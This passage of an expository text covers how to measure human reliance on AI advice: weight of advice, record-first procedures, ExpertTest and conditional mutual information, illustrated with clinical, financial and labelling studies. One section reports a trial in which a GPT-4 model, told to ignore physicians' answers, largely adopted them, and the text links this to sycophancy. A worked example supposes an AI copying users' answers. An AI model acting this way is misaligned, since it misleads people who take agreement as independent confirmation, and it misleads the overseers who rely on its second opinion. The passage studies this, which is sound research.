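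A reviewer who sides with the AI in 80% of disagreements, regardless of how the image looks, gets 760 right. The best possible score at that same rate is 830, reached by siding with the AI on all 300 blurry images and 100 of the sharp ones. The reliance loss is therefore (880 − 830)/100, or 50%, and the discrimination loss is (830 − 760)/100, or 70%. They add up to more than 100% because the reviewer did worse than the baseline.

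### The contradiction in the usual definition

Appropriate reliance is usually defined as accepting the AI's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This definition leads to the same contradiction here as it did with Group E. This reviewer accepted 160 wrong answers and rejected only 60 right ones, which would suggest too much reliance on the AI, yet the reviewer would have done better by accepting everything.

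Even the rational person fails by this definition. They accept 50 wrong answers by following the AI on every blurry image and reject 50 right ones by overruling it on every sharp image. Nobody with the same information could have made fewer mistakes on average. The usual definition depends on how each decision turned out, whereas Guo and colleagues evaluate the rule the person used to decide.

In Guo and colleagues' terms, the reviewer over-relies, since 80% is more than 60%. But simply telling the reviewer to follow the AI less would be a mistake, because at a reliance level of 60%, still without regard to the image, the reviewer would get only 740 right. That level is appropriate only for someone who also follows the AI on the right items. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that in practice, measures against one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

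### What the framework changed in a real experiment

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In the most instructive, Bansal and colleagues had people answer four-choice questions from the LSAT, an American law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants saw the AI's recommendation alone, with an explanation of its top answer, with explanations of its top two answers, or with one or two explanations depending on the case. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their results. Explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected that they had made people rely on the AI too much.

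The reanalysis partly supports this. Participants followed the AI more often than a rational person would have, but Rᵐ was very close to R in all four conditions, so following it too often reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss, and the teams achieved only a small part of the gain available to a rational person. This suggests that explanations should help people recognise the questions on which the AI tends to fail, and that a general warning to trust it less would achieve little.

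In another of the experiments, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that consistently outperformed them. The rational benchmark was barely above the baseline, so even perfect judgment could hardly have improved on the AI. Failing to beat the AI was therefore not evidence of poor judgment.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every item is different, because nobody can observe how often the AI is right on a text that occurs only once. The main estimates assume a rational person could have predicted the outcomes in the data, which overstates R and may count bad luck as poor judgment. Guo and colleagues therefore also grouped similar items and assumed the rational person could learn only from the groups, which tends to understate R. Their conclusions were the same under both methods, so the result for the LSAT experiment probably doesn't depend on which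 one is used.

With this framework, as with the weight of advice, researchers can identify excessive influence but not its cause. They can learn more about the cause by changing the advice or what people know about it.

### Advice that should have no influence

The cleanest test for anchoring uses a number that everyone can see is uninformative. In an experiment described in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of participants and then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen 10 and 45 among those who had seen 65. The 55-point difference on the wheel produced a 20-point difference in the median estimates, equivalent to giving the wheel's number a weight of about 0.36 when the appropriate weight was zero.

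The same comparison is possible with an AI. Some participants see a number that comes from a visible random draw, others see the same number as an AI's estimate, and the experimenter varies the number in both groups. Suppose the participants' estimates imply a weight of 0.3 for the random draw and 0.7 for the AI. People are clearly susceptible to anchoring, but if the AI deserved a weight of 0.8, they still used its advice too little. The researcher can't subtract 0.3 from 0.7 to find the reasonable part, because someone who has already moved most of the way to the AI's number for good reasons has less distance left for anchoring to move them.

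A random number also lacks most of what makes an AI's answer persuasive, such as a fluent explanation. The wheel experiment is good evidence that people anchor, but it gives little indication of how much of an AI's influence is anchoring.

### Advisers of different accuracy

A sensible person gives more weight to a more accurate adviser. An experimenter can use this by showing people advice from several AIs and truthfully telling them how accurate each one is, ideally with practice items so they can check this for themselves.

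For the three AIs in the earlier table, with independent errors, the best weights are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose people use 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5. They give the best AI too little weight and the worst far too much, yet their average of 0.55 is close to the ideal average of 0.5, and a study of the middle AI alone would find almost nothing wrong. The small variation in their weights is stronger evidence of anchoring than any single weight, because these people have the information that should have led them to vary the weights more.

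People can also err by giving advice too little weight, which a study that looks only for excessive trust would miss. Joshua Zonca, quoted in the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, compares a confident show-off with a cautious acquaintance who is often right. People should consider how competent each adviser is and how far to trust their confidence, and should sometimes give the advice more weight than their own opinion. They often don't, partly because of an egocentric bias in favour of their own view.

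### The same advice under another name

In source-swapping, another control, the experimenter gives everyone the same advice but tells some people that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. A third group may be given no source. Any difference in how much weight people give the advice then comes from their beliefs about the source. That difference may be reasonable if people have reason to think one source is more accurate, so the experimenter should describe both as having the same track record. Equal weights don't prove good judgment, because people could overvalue both sources by the same amount.

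*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), a project with Andreas Kappes, compared AI and human advisers in two experiments with 138 and 578 participants. Participants played a game with real payments, for 32 rounds in the first experiment and 26 in the second. In each round, they chose an investment, received advice and then made a final choice. Their average stated preference was 57 on a scale from 0 (strong preference for an AI adviser) to 100 (strong preference for a human one), with 50 meaning indifference. But they gave similar weight to advice from both sources, on average 0.43 per round.

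People with strong preferences were an exception. Those who strongly preferred human advisers followed human advice more, and those who strongly preferred AI followed AI advice more. Participants' stated intention to take the advice was a better predictor of how much they took than their preference was. Kappes and colleagues (November 2026) describe the same overall pattern in three investment experiments, which may include these two. Participants preferred human advice, but human and AI advice influenced them to a similar degree.

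An average weight of 0.43 would be nearly ideal if participants and advisers were equally accurate and erred independently, but far too low if the advisers were twice as accurate. The experiments therefore give little reason to think people defer to AI in particular, but they don't show whether people weighed either kind of advice well.

Results from other experiments with investment advice differ on which source has more influence. In a master's thesis at the London School of Economics, Roberts varied whether 384 participants believed that advice came from a human or an AI, and they favoured the advice labelled as human. Human involvement can have this effect without improving the advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment at a bank in which involving a human adviser in an AI-based service benefited customers largely because it made the advice more emotionally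 appealing.

*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found the reverse in three experiments with 1,176 participants, who followed recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional. Yet when participants could choose their adviser, most picked the professional. The recommendations actually came from different sources, so participants may have found ChatGPT's more convincing once they read them. People's stated preferences are a poor guide to whose advice they will follow. So surveys that find a preference for human forecasters, like the one of 3,600 Americans in the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024), are weak evidence that human judgments will stay independent of an AI.

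### Was it the AI or the wrong information?

The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial scored lower when ChatGPT's recommendations contained planted errors. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that wrong information from any source may cause such a loss. A physician who read the same mistaken paragraph in a referral letter or a textbook might have made the same mistake. The trial compared correct with incorrect recommendations, all under ChatGPT's name, so it cannot show whether the source mattered.

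A further pair of groups could. They would receive the same two sets of recommendations, word for word, but from a colleague or a reference book with the same stated accuracy. If R is the score with right recommendations and W the score with wrong ones, then

effect particular to AI = (R − W with AI as the source) − (R − W with the other source)

A difference near zero would support the objection. A clearly positive difference would justify speaking of automation bias, and a negative one would mean that physicians are more easily misled by colleagues than by the AI. The comparison needs both a group given wrong recommendations from a colleague and a matching group given right ones, because physicians may respond differently to a colleague than to an AI whether or not the advice is right.

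Such a trial would need roughly 470 physicians to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points. This estimate is based on Qazi and colleagues' trial of 44 physicians, where the confidence interval implies a standard error of about 2.9 points. With 88 physicians in four groups of the same size, the difference between two such effects would have a standard error of about 4.1 points.

The objection concerns what caused the loss, not whether the physicians' verdicts depend on the AI. Even if wrong text misleads physicians equally whatever its source, their verdicts still change with the AI's output, so a hospital cannot count them as causally independent. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. Warnings about AI would be useful if the label itself makes people careless, but of little use if people would believe the same paragraph from anyone.

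### Chatbots and paid human advisers

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, come close to running this comparison outside medicine. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. A chatbot promoted either the better or the worse fund. For comparison, human advisers who earned money for steering people did the same.

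In a study of 3,700 people described in Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), the share who chose the better fund fell from 64% to 34% when the chatbot promoted the worse one, and rose by more than 20 points when it promoted the better one. If the chatbot only ever moved people towards the fund it promoted, it persuaded more than 55% of those who would otherwise have chosen the worse fund and about 47% of those who would otherwise have chosen the better one. Its influence was therefore almost as strong when it was wrong as when it was right, which is close to echoing.

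Following the chatbot may have been reasonable for some participants. More than a third of people chose the worse fund without its advice, and someone who cannot tell two funds apart has some reason to listen to an adviser. Participants' response to a conflict of interest is harder to defend. In one version, the chatbot belonged to a bank, and participants learned that the bank could profit from their choice. This should have made them more cautious, but a University of Bayreuth (2026) press release reports that it did not measurably reduce the chatbot's influence. As with the three AIs of different accuracy, people had information about the adviser's reliability and seem to have made little use of it.

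Human advisers also steered people towards the fund they promoted, though significantly less than the chatbot did. Both results bear on the objection by Zwaan and colleagues. At least part of the harm is not specific to AI, since wrong advice from humans also misled people, but the chatbot's larger effect shows that the source made some difference.

The fund experiment does not show that the name "AI" made the difference, because the chatbot and the human advisers wrote their own messages. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) found large differences between what language models and human advisers wrote when discussing a charitable donation with participants. The models gave more facts, and more often stated an opinion and justified their recommendation. Participants also rated the models as more convincing, although donations did not differ between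 people advised by a model, those advised by a human and those with no adviser. To separate the effect of the label from that of the arguments in the fund experiment, the human advisers would have to send the chatbot's messages under their own names.

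## Whether people should judge before or after seeing the AI

To calculate a weight of advice or a reliance level, a researcher has to know what a person thought before seeing the AI's answer, and the simplest way to find out is to ask. In a record-first procedure, the person studies the item and commits to a judgment, H0, which they can no longer edit. They then see the AI's output, A, and give a final judgment, H1, which may repeat H0 or replace it. In pre-annotation, the AI's label is on the screen from the start, so H1 is the only human judgment on record.

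### What a first verdict makes visible

Suppose a radiologist judges five scans under the record-first procedure:

| Scan | First verdict | AI | Second verdict | Truth | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Benign | Malignant | Malignant | Malignant | Switched, rightly |
| 2 | Benign | Malignant | Malignant | Benign | Switched, wrongly |
| 3 | Benign | Malignant | Benign | Benign | Kept, rightly |
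| 4 | Benign | Malignant | Benign | Malignant | Kept, wrongly |
| 5 | Malignant | Malignant | Malignant | Malignant | Agreed from the start |

Without the first verdicts, scans 1 and 5 would look identical, although the AI's answer apparently corrected a mistake on one and made no difference on the other. When an item has more than two possible answers, the record also shows which people switch from their own answer to a third one instead of the AI's.

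If people don't record a judgment before seeing the AI's, researchers can try to infer its influence from how often the answers match, as in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. In the assisted consultations, the AI listened and displayed its suggestions throughout, so physicians could not be asked for a diagnosis before seeing them. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first-listed diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of assisted consultations and 38.8% of unassisted ones, where the AI ran unseen in the background. Most of the matches in the assisted group were therefore probably mistakes the physicians would have made without the AI. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and there is no way to tell which assisted physicians already had the wrong diagnosis in mind.

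### A trial of both orders

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They suspected that an AI's diagnosis sways clinicians more when they see it before making their own, partly because an earlier radiology study, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi, Lungren and colleagues, 2022), had found this anchoring effect. Seventy American physicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases that Goh and colleagues had also used. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions.

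In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians wrote down their own answers using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google, pasted the case and those answers into the system, read its response, and then kept or revised what they had written. Graders who did not know the source of an answer scored the reasoning:

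| | Mean score |
| --- | --- |
| AI-second group, first answers | 75% |
| AI-second group, final answers | 82% |
| AI-first group, final answers | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the final scores was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). These intervals may be somewhat too narrow, because the researchers randomized whole sessions of up to five people but did not account for differences between sessions in their analysis.

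No group worked without AI throughout, so the 75% comes from physicians who knew they would get the AI's help and might have tried less hard because of it. However, the physicians in Goh and colleagues' control group, who expected no AI help, had a median score of 74% on the same cases. The graders and participants were different, but the similar scores suggest that any loss of effort was small.

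The first answers also make it possible to see losses that are not visible in the average. On the final diagnosis and next steps, worth four points per case, scores rose in 52 of the 146 cases, by a total of 102 points, and fell in 12, by a total of 13. Physicians in the AI-first group may also have given up better ideas of their own after reading the model's, but there is no record of those ideas.

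### When the AI has seen the human's answer

In the study reported in Everett and colleagues' 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, the model in the AI-second group was explicitly instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers. While reading the transcripts, the person running the sessions began to doubt that it did. The researchers therefore took a sample of 58 responses, 29 from each group and matched by case, and compared them all with the first answers of physicians in the AI-second group.

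When the model had seen the physician's answers, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it had not. Recommended next steps overlapped completely in 52% of cases when it had seen the answers and 24% when it had not. This analysis was unplanned and the sample is small, but 14 cases out of 29 against 1 out of 29 is very unlikely to be chance. Everett and colleagues link the result to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which training on human ratings can encourage.

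An AI's second opinion is less useful if the person's answer influences it. Suppose a person is right on 70% of yes-or-no items and an AI on 85%, with independent errors. They agree on 64% of items, and when they agree they are right 93% of the time. Then suppose the AI sees the person's answer first and adopts it in half of the disagreements, regardless of who is right. Agreement rises to 82%, the AI's accuracy falls to 77.5%, and a shared answer is right only 79% of the time. A person who takes the agreement as confirmation will be too confident. A researcher will also misread the record, because items on which the AI switched to the person's answer look like items on which two independent judges agreed, and they drop out of any measure based on disagreements.

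It also complicates the comparison between the two orders, because the content of the advice changed along with the order. The AI-first group may have chosen better diagnoses and next steps because its members had not already committed to an answer, or because the model gave them ideas that differed more from their own. The trial cannot separate these explanations.

The remedy is to run the AI on the item alone, store its output, and reveal it after the person has answered. Telling the AI to ignore the person's answer is not enough, as this trial shows. If the system is also meant to compare the two answers, it can do so afterwards in a separate step.

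### Sleep scorers who added marks but rarely deleted them

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight professionals marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep visible in brain-wave recordings. They first scored about three hours of sleep from each of two patients without AI. They then went through the same recordings again with an AI's suggestions and could add or delete marks. The AI had no access to their answers.

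On average, the scorers did not improve after seeing the AI's output. Their F1 score, which combines precision (the share of marks that are correct) and recall (the share of true arousals that are marked), was 0.57 both before and after. Recall rose because the scorers found arousals they had missed, but precision fell because they also accepted many false ones.

That result depends on the reference standard. For this comparison, Kraft and colleagues used a consensus built from the participants' own unassisted marks and the original hospital annotations. They also compared the scorers with the hospital annotations alone, and on that standard the average F1 score rose from 0.42 to 0.56. Summing the published counts for the eight scorers shows how differently the two standards treat the same changes:

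| Reference standard | Net marks added | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus | 374 | 101 | 273 | 27% |
| Hospital annotations | 374 | 239 | 135 | 64% |

Both standards are biased. The consensus is biased towards H0 because it includes H0, and the hospital annotations are biased towards the AI because it was trained on annotations of the same kind. The participants also agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance, so it is hard to know what the correct answers were.

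Kraft and colleagues conclude from the consensus results that the scorers could not reliably tell the AI's right suggestions from its wrong ones. Based on the counts, the scorers may have done slightly better than that. If nearly all the additions were AI suggestions, the scorers accepted at least half of the correct suggestions they had not already marked, and between 25% and 41% of the wrong ones. That is better than echoing the AI, but there were so many wrong suggestions that the F1 score did not improve.

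The scorers also rarely deleted their own marks. Only one of the eight deleted any when the AI gave no explanations, and half did when it gave them. They may have been attached to their first judgments, but the system also highlighted places where the AI had found an arousal, which makes a missed arousal easier to notice than a false mark.

The same people scored two further recordings with the AI's suggestions visible from the start. In one, a scorer looked only at the places the AI had highlighted and skipped the rest, which an independent first pass would have prevented. The scorers undercounted arousals by about 24 percentage points more with help from the start than with help afterwards. However, each condition used a different patient's recording, which all eight people scored, so some of this difference may be due to the patients.

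### A labelling project that hides the model's answers

Asking people for their judgment before they see the AI's output is also practical in routine data work. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language-learning company Duolingo relabelled short sentences in eleven languages by what they imply about the speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian. Duolingo needs these labels so that the characters in its app say things that suit them. Annotators labelled each sentence without seeing the model's output. A senior expert then reviewed some of the sentences where the annotator and the model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

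A different person gives the second verdict, so the procedure protects H0 but doesn't measure how much the AI would have changed the annotator's judgment. It still uses the model's ability to find what people miss. In the company's older labels, people rarely assigned an attribute wrongly but often overlooked one, and the model found some of the missed cases, including an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

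Even with the model's answers hidden, a model could still have influenced the annotators. Experts wrote the labelling guidelines after asking GPT-4o to find patterns in sample sentences, so a model helped define what counted as a correct label. Each language also had only one annotator, so the study could not measure how consistently different people would apply the guidelines. To avoid anchoring, Gao and colleagues had annotators judge before seeing the model's answers, but they did not test this order against the reverse.

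### Side effects of asking first

People who give an answer before seeing the AI's output may anchor on it and defend it, especially if a colleague or employer can see that they changed their mind. They would then follow the AI less than if they had seen its output first, so a study that records their answers beforehand would understate the AI's influence in workplaces that show the output from the start.

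Asking for a verdict first may also change how hard people think. Someone who has to record an answer may read more carefully than usual, while someone who expects the AI's answer in a minute may just guess. A careless H0 makes the AI look more useful than it is, because the person then corrects errors they would not have made on their own. Judging first also takes longer. Physicians in Everett and colleagues' AI-second group spent 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 in the AI-first group. The difference was not significant until the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions, which increased it to 92 seconds.

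Another objection is that people do some tasks badly alone. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* (Dietz, 2026) accepts that grading a language model's output before seeing an AI's score removes anchoring, but argues that it leaves the grader without support. Few people can reliably use a complicated rubric to reduce a long answer to one number. Two graders may interpret the rubric differently or overlook different passages, and graders often revise their criteria as they go. In a record-first study, these revisions could cause changes between H0 and H1 that are unrelated to the AI's opinion.

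Dietz proposes that experts decide which pieces of information a good answer must contain and that a language model search each answer for them. This keeps the human contribution independent of the AI's score and uses people for the part that needs their expertise. But the experts no longer judge each answer, so there is no H0 to check the model's search against, and someone would still have to judge a sample of answers to see whether the model found the right passages.

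People judging "unassisted" can still use aids other than the AI, which weakens the objection. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' study had reference works and search engines for their first answers. Graders could likewise have a checklist, worked examples, or several narrow questions in place of one broad score. The record-first procedure only requires withholding the AI's opinion on the item.

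Some evidence suggests that people perform better when they see the AI's output immediately. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 clinical studies and found larger gains when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they judged first. A comparison across studies is weaker evidence than a randomized one, because the studies may also differ in their tasks, AIs and clinicians. Larger gains also would not show more independent judgment, just as Group E's gains did not.

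### The group that never records a first verdict

Because asking for a first verdict may change the second one, a record-first study on its own cannot reveal what people would do if nobody asked. That requires another group, chosen at random, who see the AI's output from the start and give only a final verdict. Suppose two such groups judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no items, and the AI is right on 800 of them:

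| | Correct where AI right | Correct where AI wrong | Total correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI shown from the start | 760 of 800 | 80 of 200 | 840 |
| First verdict recorded | 704 of 800 | 104 of 200 | 808 |

In this invented case, people who answer before seeing the AI's answers catch 24 more of its errors but reject 56 more of its correct answers. A researcher who studied only this group would conclude that reviewers catch 52% of the AI's errors, but reviewers who see its answers immediately catch 40%. An employer who wants the most correct answers should show the AI's output immediately. If the AI were right on fewer than about 63% of items, and people caught errors and rejected correct answers at the same rates, asking people to answer first would give more correct answers. Asking first may also be better when missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a correct answer.

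Like the orthopedic study, a record-first study also needs a group that answers twice without the AI, to measure the value of a second look. Everett and colleagues' trial had a group that saw the AI first but none that answered twice without it, and the sleep study had no separate groups.

An organisation can run part of the comparison during ordinary work. It can store the AI's output for every item in advance, then ask people for a verdict before showing them the output for a random tenth of items, and show the output immediately for the rest. The tenth provides a continuing supply of unassisted verdicts with little extra work, and the difference between final verdicts on the two sets estimates the effect of asking first. The estimate will be too small if people begin to form their own opinion on every item before looking at the AI's, though an employer might welcome that habit.

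## Testing whether the human adds information the AI lacks

If an organisation asks for verdicts first and stores the AI's output in advance, H0 and A cannot affect each other on any item. If it can also establish Y for enough items, it can test directly whether the human adds information, by checking whether H still helps to predict Y once A is known.

Suppose that in the 1,000-item example with Groups E and S, half of the correct answers are "yes", and the people and the AI each err equally often on "yes" and "no" items. The AI then answers "yes" on 500 items and is right on 400 of them (80%). Where the unassisted person also answered "yes", the AI is right on 88% (290 of 330). Where the person answered "no", it is right on only 65% (110 of 170). If the person's answer added no information, both figures would be about 80%.

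A gap this wide on 500 items is very unlikely to be due to chance. With fewer items, or with an AI that gives a score instead of one of two answers, an analyst needs a formal test.

### Swapping verdicts between matching items

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised such a test and called it ExpertTest. It doesn't require a model of how the person makes decisions. Write X for everything about an item that an algorithm has to work with. The null hypothesis is that the person's verdict and the truth are independent once X is fixed:

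P(H | X, Y) = P(H | X)

If this is true and two items have the same X, it makes no difference which of the person's two verdicts belongs to which item. Swapping the verdicts should create errors about as often as it removes them. But if the person knows something relevant that X leaves out, most swaps that matter will do harm. The test has five steps:

1. Find L pairs of items whose inputs are identical, or as similar as possible, using no item twice.
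2. Count the person's errors on these items.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap the two verdicts if it lands heads, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step K times, for example 1,000.
5. Calculate τ, the share of the K shuffled datasets with fewer errors than the real one, breaking ties at random.

A small τ means the person's real verdicts beat almost every reshuffling of them. The p-value is τ plus 1/(K + 1), a small allowance for the limited number of shuffles.

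More pairs make the test more sensitive, but they also force the analyst to match items that are less alike. If the inputs in a pair differ, the person may have judged the two items differently because of something in X, and the test could wrongly count this as extra knowledge. Alur and colleagues calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the rate of such false alarms. With 100 pairs, that limit rises by 63 percentage points if one arrangement of the verdicts in each pair has a true probability of 51% instead of 50%. The actual increase could be much smaller, but exact matches are clearly valuable.

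### Emergency physicians and a bleeding score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors can estimate the risk to such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The human judgment being tested was the doctor's decision to admit or discharge the patient. The study counted admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and discharge as incorrect if the patient had to return to hospital within 30 days.

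| Decision rule | Admitted | Accuracy | Patients with a bad outcome admitted | Other patients discharged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Judged by accuracy alone, the physicians look replaceable by a rule. Admitting every patient with a score above 1 would have caught almost as many of the serious cases and sent home more of the patients whose cases were not serious.

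ExpertTest gave a different result. Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine inputs. In 956 pairs, swapping the decisions would not have changed the number of errors, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. In 42 of the other 44, the physicians had admitted the patient who turned out to need it and discharged the one who did not, and in two they had done the reverse (p < 0.001). With 100 pairs, the split was 5 to 1. About 6% of the shuffled datasets then had fewer errors than the real one, so a study of that size would have narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold.

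The physicians' decisions therefore seem to contain information that no algorithm could extract from those nine inputs, though an AI that read the whole medical record might still have it. The information may include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which the score omits but a physician can ask about.

The test assumes that the verdict does not affect the outcome, and Alur and colleagues acknowledge that it often does. Here, urgent treatment counts as a bad outcome, and admitted patients are easier to treat urgently than patients at home, so admission could predict the outcome partly by making it more likely. Two features of the data limit this problem. A different specialist usually decided on the treatment, and discharged patients who returned within 30 days also counted. An effect of this kind would probably have to be strong to produce a split of 42 to 2.

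### How a less accurate person can still add something

Alur and colleagues explain the result with a simple model in which an outcome is the sum of two quantities, X and U, plus noise. The algorithm sees only X but uses it precisely. The expert sees both but judges only whether each is above or below average, and does so somewhat inconsistently. The algorithm can easily be more accurate than this expert. But the expert's judgment is the only available evidence about U, so combining it with the algorithm's prediction can give a better prediction than the algorithm's alone.

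Accuracy also depends on how cautious people are. The emergency physicians wanted to avoid sending a seriously ill person home, so they admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had a bad outcome. Their caution lowered their accuracy, but it does not mean they knew less.

ExpertTest can also take the AI's output as X. The analyst then pairs items on which the AI gave the same answer and tests whether the person adds information to this particular AI's output. This test is easier to pass, because the person only has to notice something in the inputs that the AI handled badly. If the AI reports its confidence, the pairs should match on that too. For example, the AI might label two scans "benign", one with 99% confidence and the other with 55%. A reviewer who is more suspicious of the second scan adds information beyond the label, but perhaps none beyond the confidence score.

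Close matches are very rare when the inputs are images or long texts, and Alur and colleagues say their procedure does not scale naturally to such data. They suggest instead training one model to predict Y from X and another to predict Y from X and H, then comparing the two on new items. If the second model predicts better, the person's verdict adds information beyond what the first model learned from X.

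### University advisers

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted ExpertTest to college advising. At Georgia State University, an early-warning algorithm flagged students at risk, and advisers met the students and chose what to do. A trial assigned 520 students to this programme. Their five advisers logged 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 interventions they had used, such as correcting a student's schedule or suggesting career counselling. The researchers tested whether using an intervention was related to a student's later grades or persistence, after accounting for the data an algorithm would have had.

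Five interventions passed at the 5% level, whereas about one would be expected to pass by chance in 20 tests. These five made up roughly two thirds of the interventions the advisers carried out. In their written comments, the advisers also mentioned relevant facts that were missing from the university's administrative data, including money troubles and personal circumstances.

But the test result is harder to interpret for an adviser's action than for a physician's prediction, because the action is meant to change the outcome. If career counselling helped all students equally and advisers assigned it at random, students who received it would still do better, and the intervention could pass the test. Schechtman and colleagues therefore treat passing as necessary but not sufficient for expertise, and prove that observational data alone cannot establish expertise.

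### When the person has seen the AI's output

Using H0, the test shows whether the person knows something that isn't in the AI's output. Using H1, it shows whether any of that knowledge remains in the verdict the organisation will use.

If an analyst pairs items with the same A and tests the H1 of someone who always copies the AI, both verdicts in every pair are the same. Swapping them never changes the number of errors, so the test cannot reject the null hypothesis. The test will also rarely reject it for someone who copies most of the time and otherwise guesses, because swapping their verdicts removes errors as often as it adds them. If the test rejects the null hypothesis for people's H0 but not for the same people's H1, on a similar number of items, the assistance has probably displaced much of what they knew.

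The analyst must account for everything the AI showed the person. If the emergency physicians had also consulted an AI that reads nurses' notes, a test based on the nine inputs would credit the physicians with whatever the AI had found in the notes. A smaller version of the problem occurs when an AI labels a mole "benign" but mentions an irregular border in its explanation. Someone who answers "malignant" because of the border has added information to the AI's label but possibly not to its full output.

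Passing the test with H1 does not show that a verdict is causally independent of the AI. Group S changed its answer in many disagreements and would still pass easily. A p-value also does not measure how much a person adds, since even a trivial contribution becomes statistically significant with enough items.

### Measuring the contribution in bits

Conditional mutual information measures the size of the contribution. It is the average amount by which learning H reduces uncertainty about Y when A is already known:

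I(H; Y | A) = Σ P(a, h, y) log₂ [P(y | a, h) / P(y | a)]

The sum runs over every combination of AI output, human verdict and correct answer. If H adds no information, the two probabilities in the bracket are always equal, so each logarithm is zero and the total is zero.

For yes-or-no items, it is easier to calculate the uncertainty before and after learning H and subtract. If one answer has probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

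−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Uncertainty about whether the AI is right is 1 bit when right and wrong are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. In the 1,000-item example, the AI is right 80% of the time, so the uncertainty is 0.722 bits. The human's unassisted verdict agrees with the AI on 660 items, where the AI is right 87.9% of the time and 0.533 bits remain. On the other 340, the AI is right 64.7% of the time and 0.937 bits remain. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.66 × 0.533 + 0.34 × 0.937, or 0.670 bits. The verdict therefore adds 0.722 − 0.670, or 0.052 bits per item.

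The same calculation for the two assisted groups gives:

| | Unassisted | Group E | Group S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 700 | 790 | 835 |
| Items on which person and AI agree | 660 | 966 | 855 |
| AI right when they agree | 87.9% | 80.5% | 87.1% |
| AI right when they disagree | 64.7% | 64.7% | 37.9% |
| Uncertainty left (bits) | 0.670 | 0.719 | 0.612 |
| Information added (bits) | 0.052 | 0.003 | 0.110 |

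Group E's accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, but its verdict lost about 94% of the value it added to the AI's answer. The group's disagreements with the AI are as informative as before, but there are only 34 of them. When the group agrees with the AI, the chance that the AI is right rises only from 80% to 80.5%. Someone who already has the AI's answer would therefore learn almost nothing from this group.

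Group S's assisted verdict (H1) adds twice as much information as its unassisted verdict (H0), even though the group adopted many of the AI's answers. If H1 were only a mixture of the person's first answer, the AI's answer and chance, it could not add more than H0 did. These people must therefore have used something their first answers left out, such as how sure they were or what they noticed on a second look.

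Small samples make people look more informative than they are. The formula never gives a negative result, so chance differences always count as information. With 1,000 yes-or-no items, a human verdict that adds nothing will appear to add about 0.0014 bits on average, which is almost half of Group E's figure. With 100 items, it will appear to add about 0.014 bits. An analyst can estimate this excess by repeatedly shuffling the verdicts among items with the same AI output, then subtract it.

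### Information that changes no decision

The human's unassisted verdict adds information, but someone who considers all errors equally bad should still always follow the AI, because it is right in 64.7% of the disagreements.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure the practical value instead. They compare the best average payoff available to a rational decision-maker who knows both A and H with the best available from A alone. To estimate it, they train one model to predict Y from both and one from A, choose the best action under each, and average the difference in payoff. The result depends on what errors cost. Suppose "yes" means that a patient has a disease, and that a missed disease is either as bad as a false alarm or three times as bad. The savings per 1,000 items, in units of one false alarm,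 are:

| | Equal costs | A missed disease costs three times as much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unassisted verdict | 0 | 70 |
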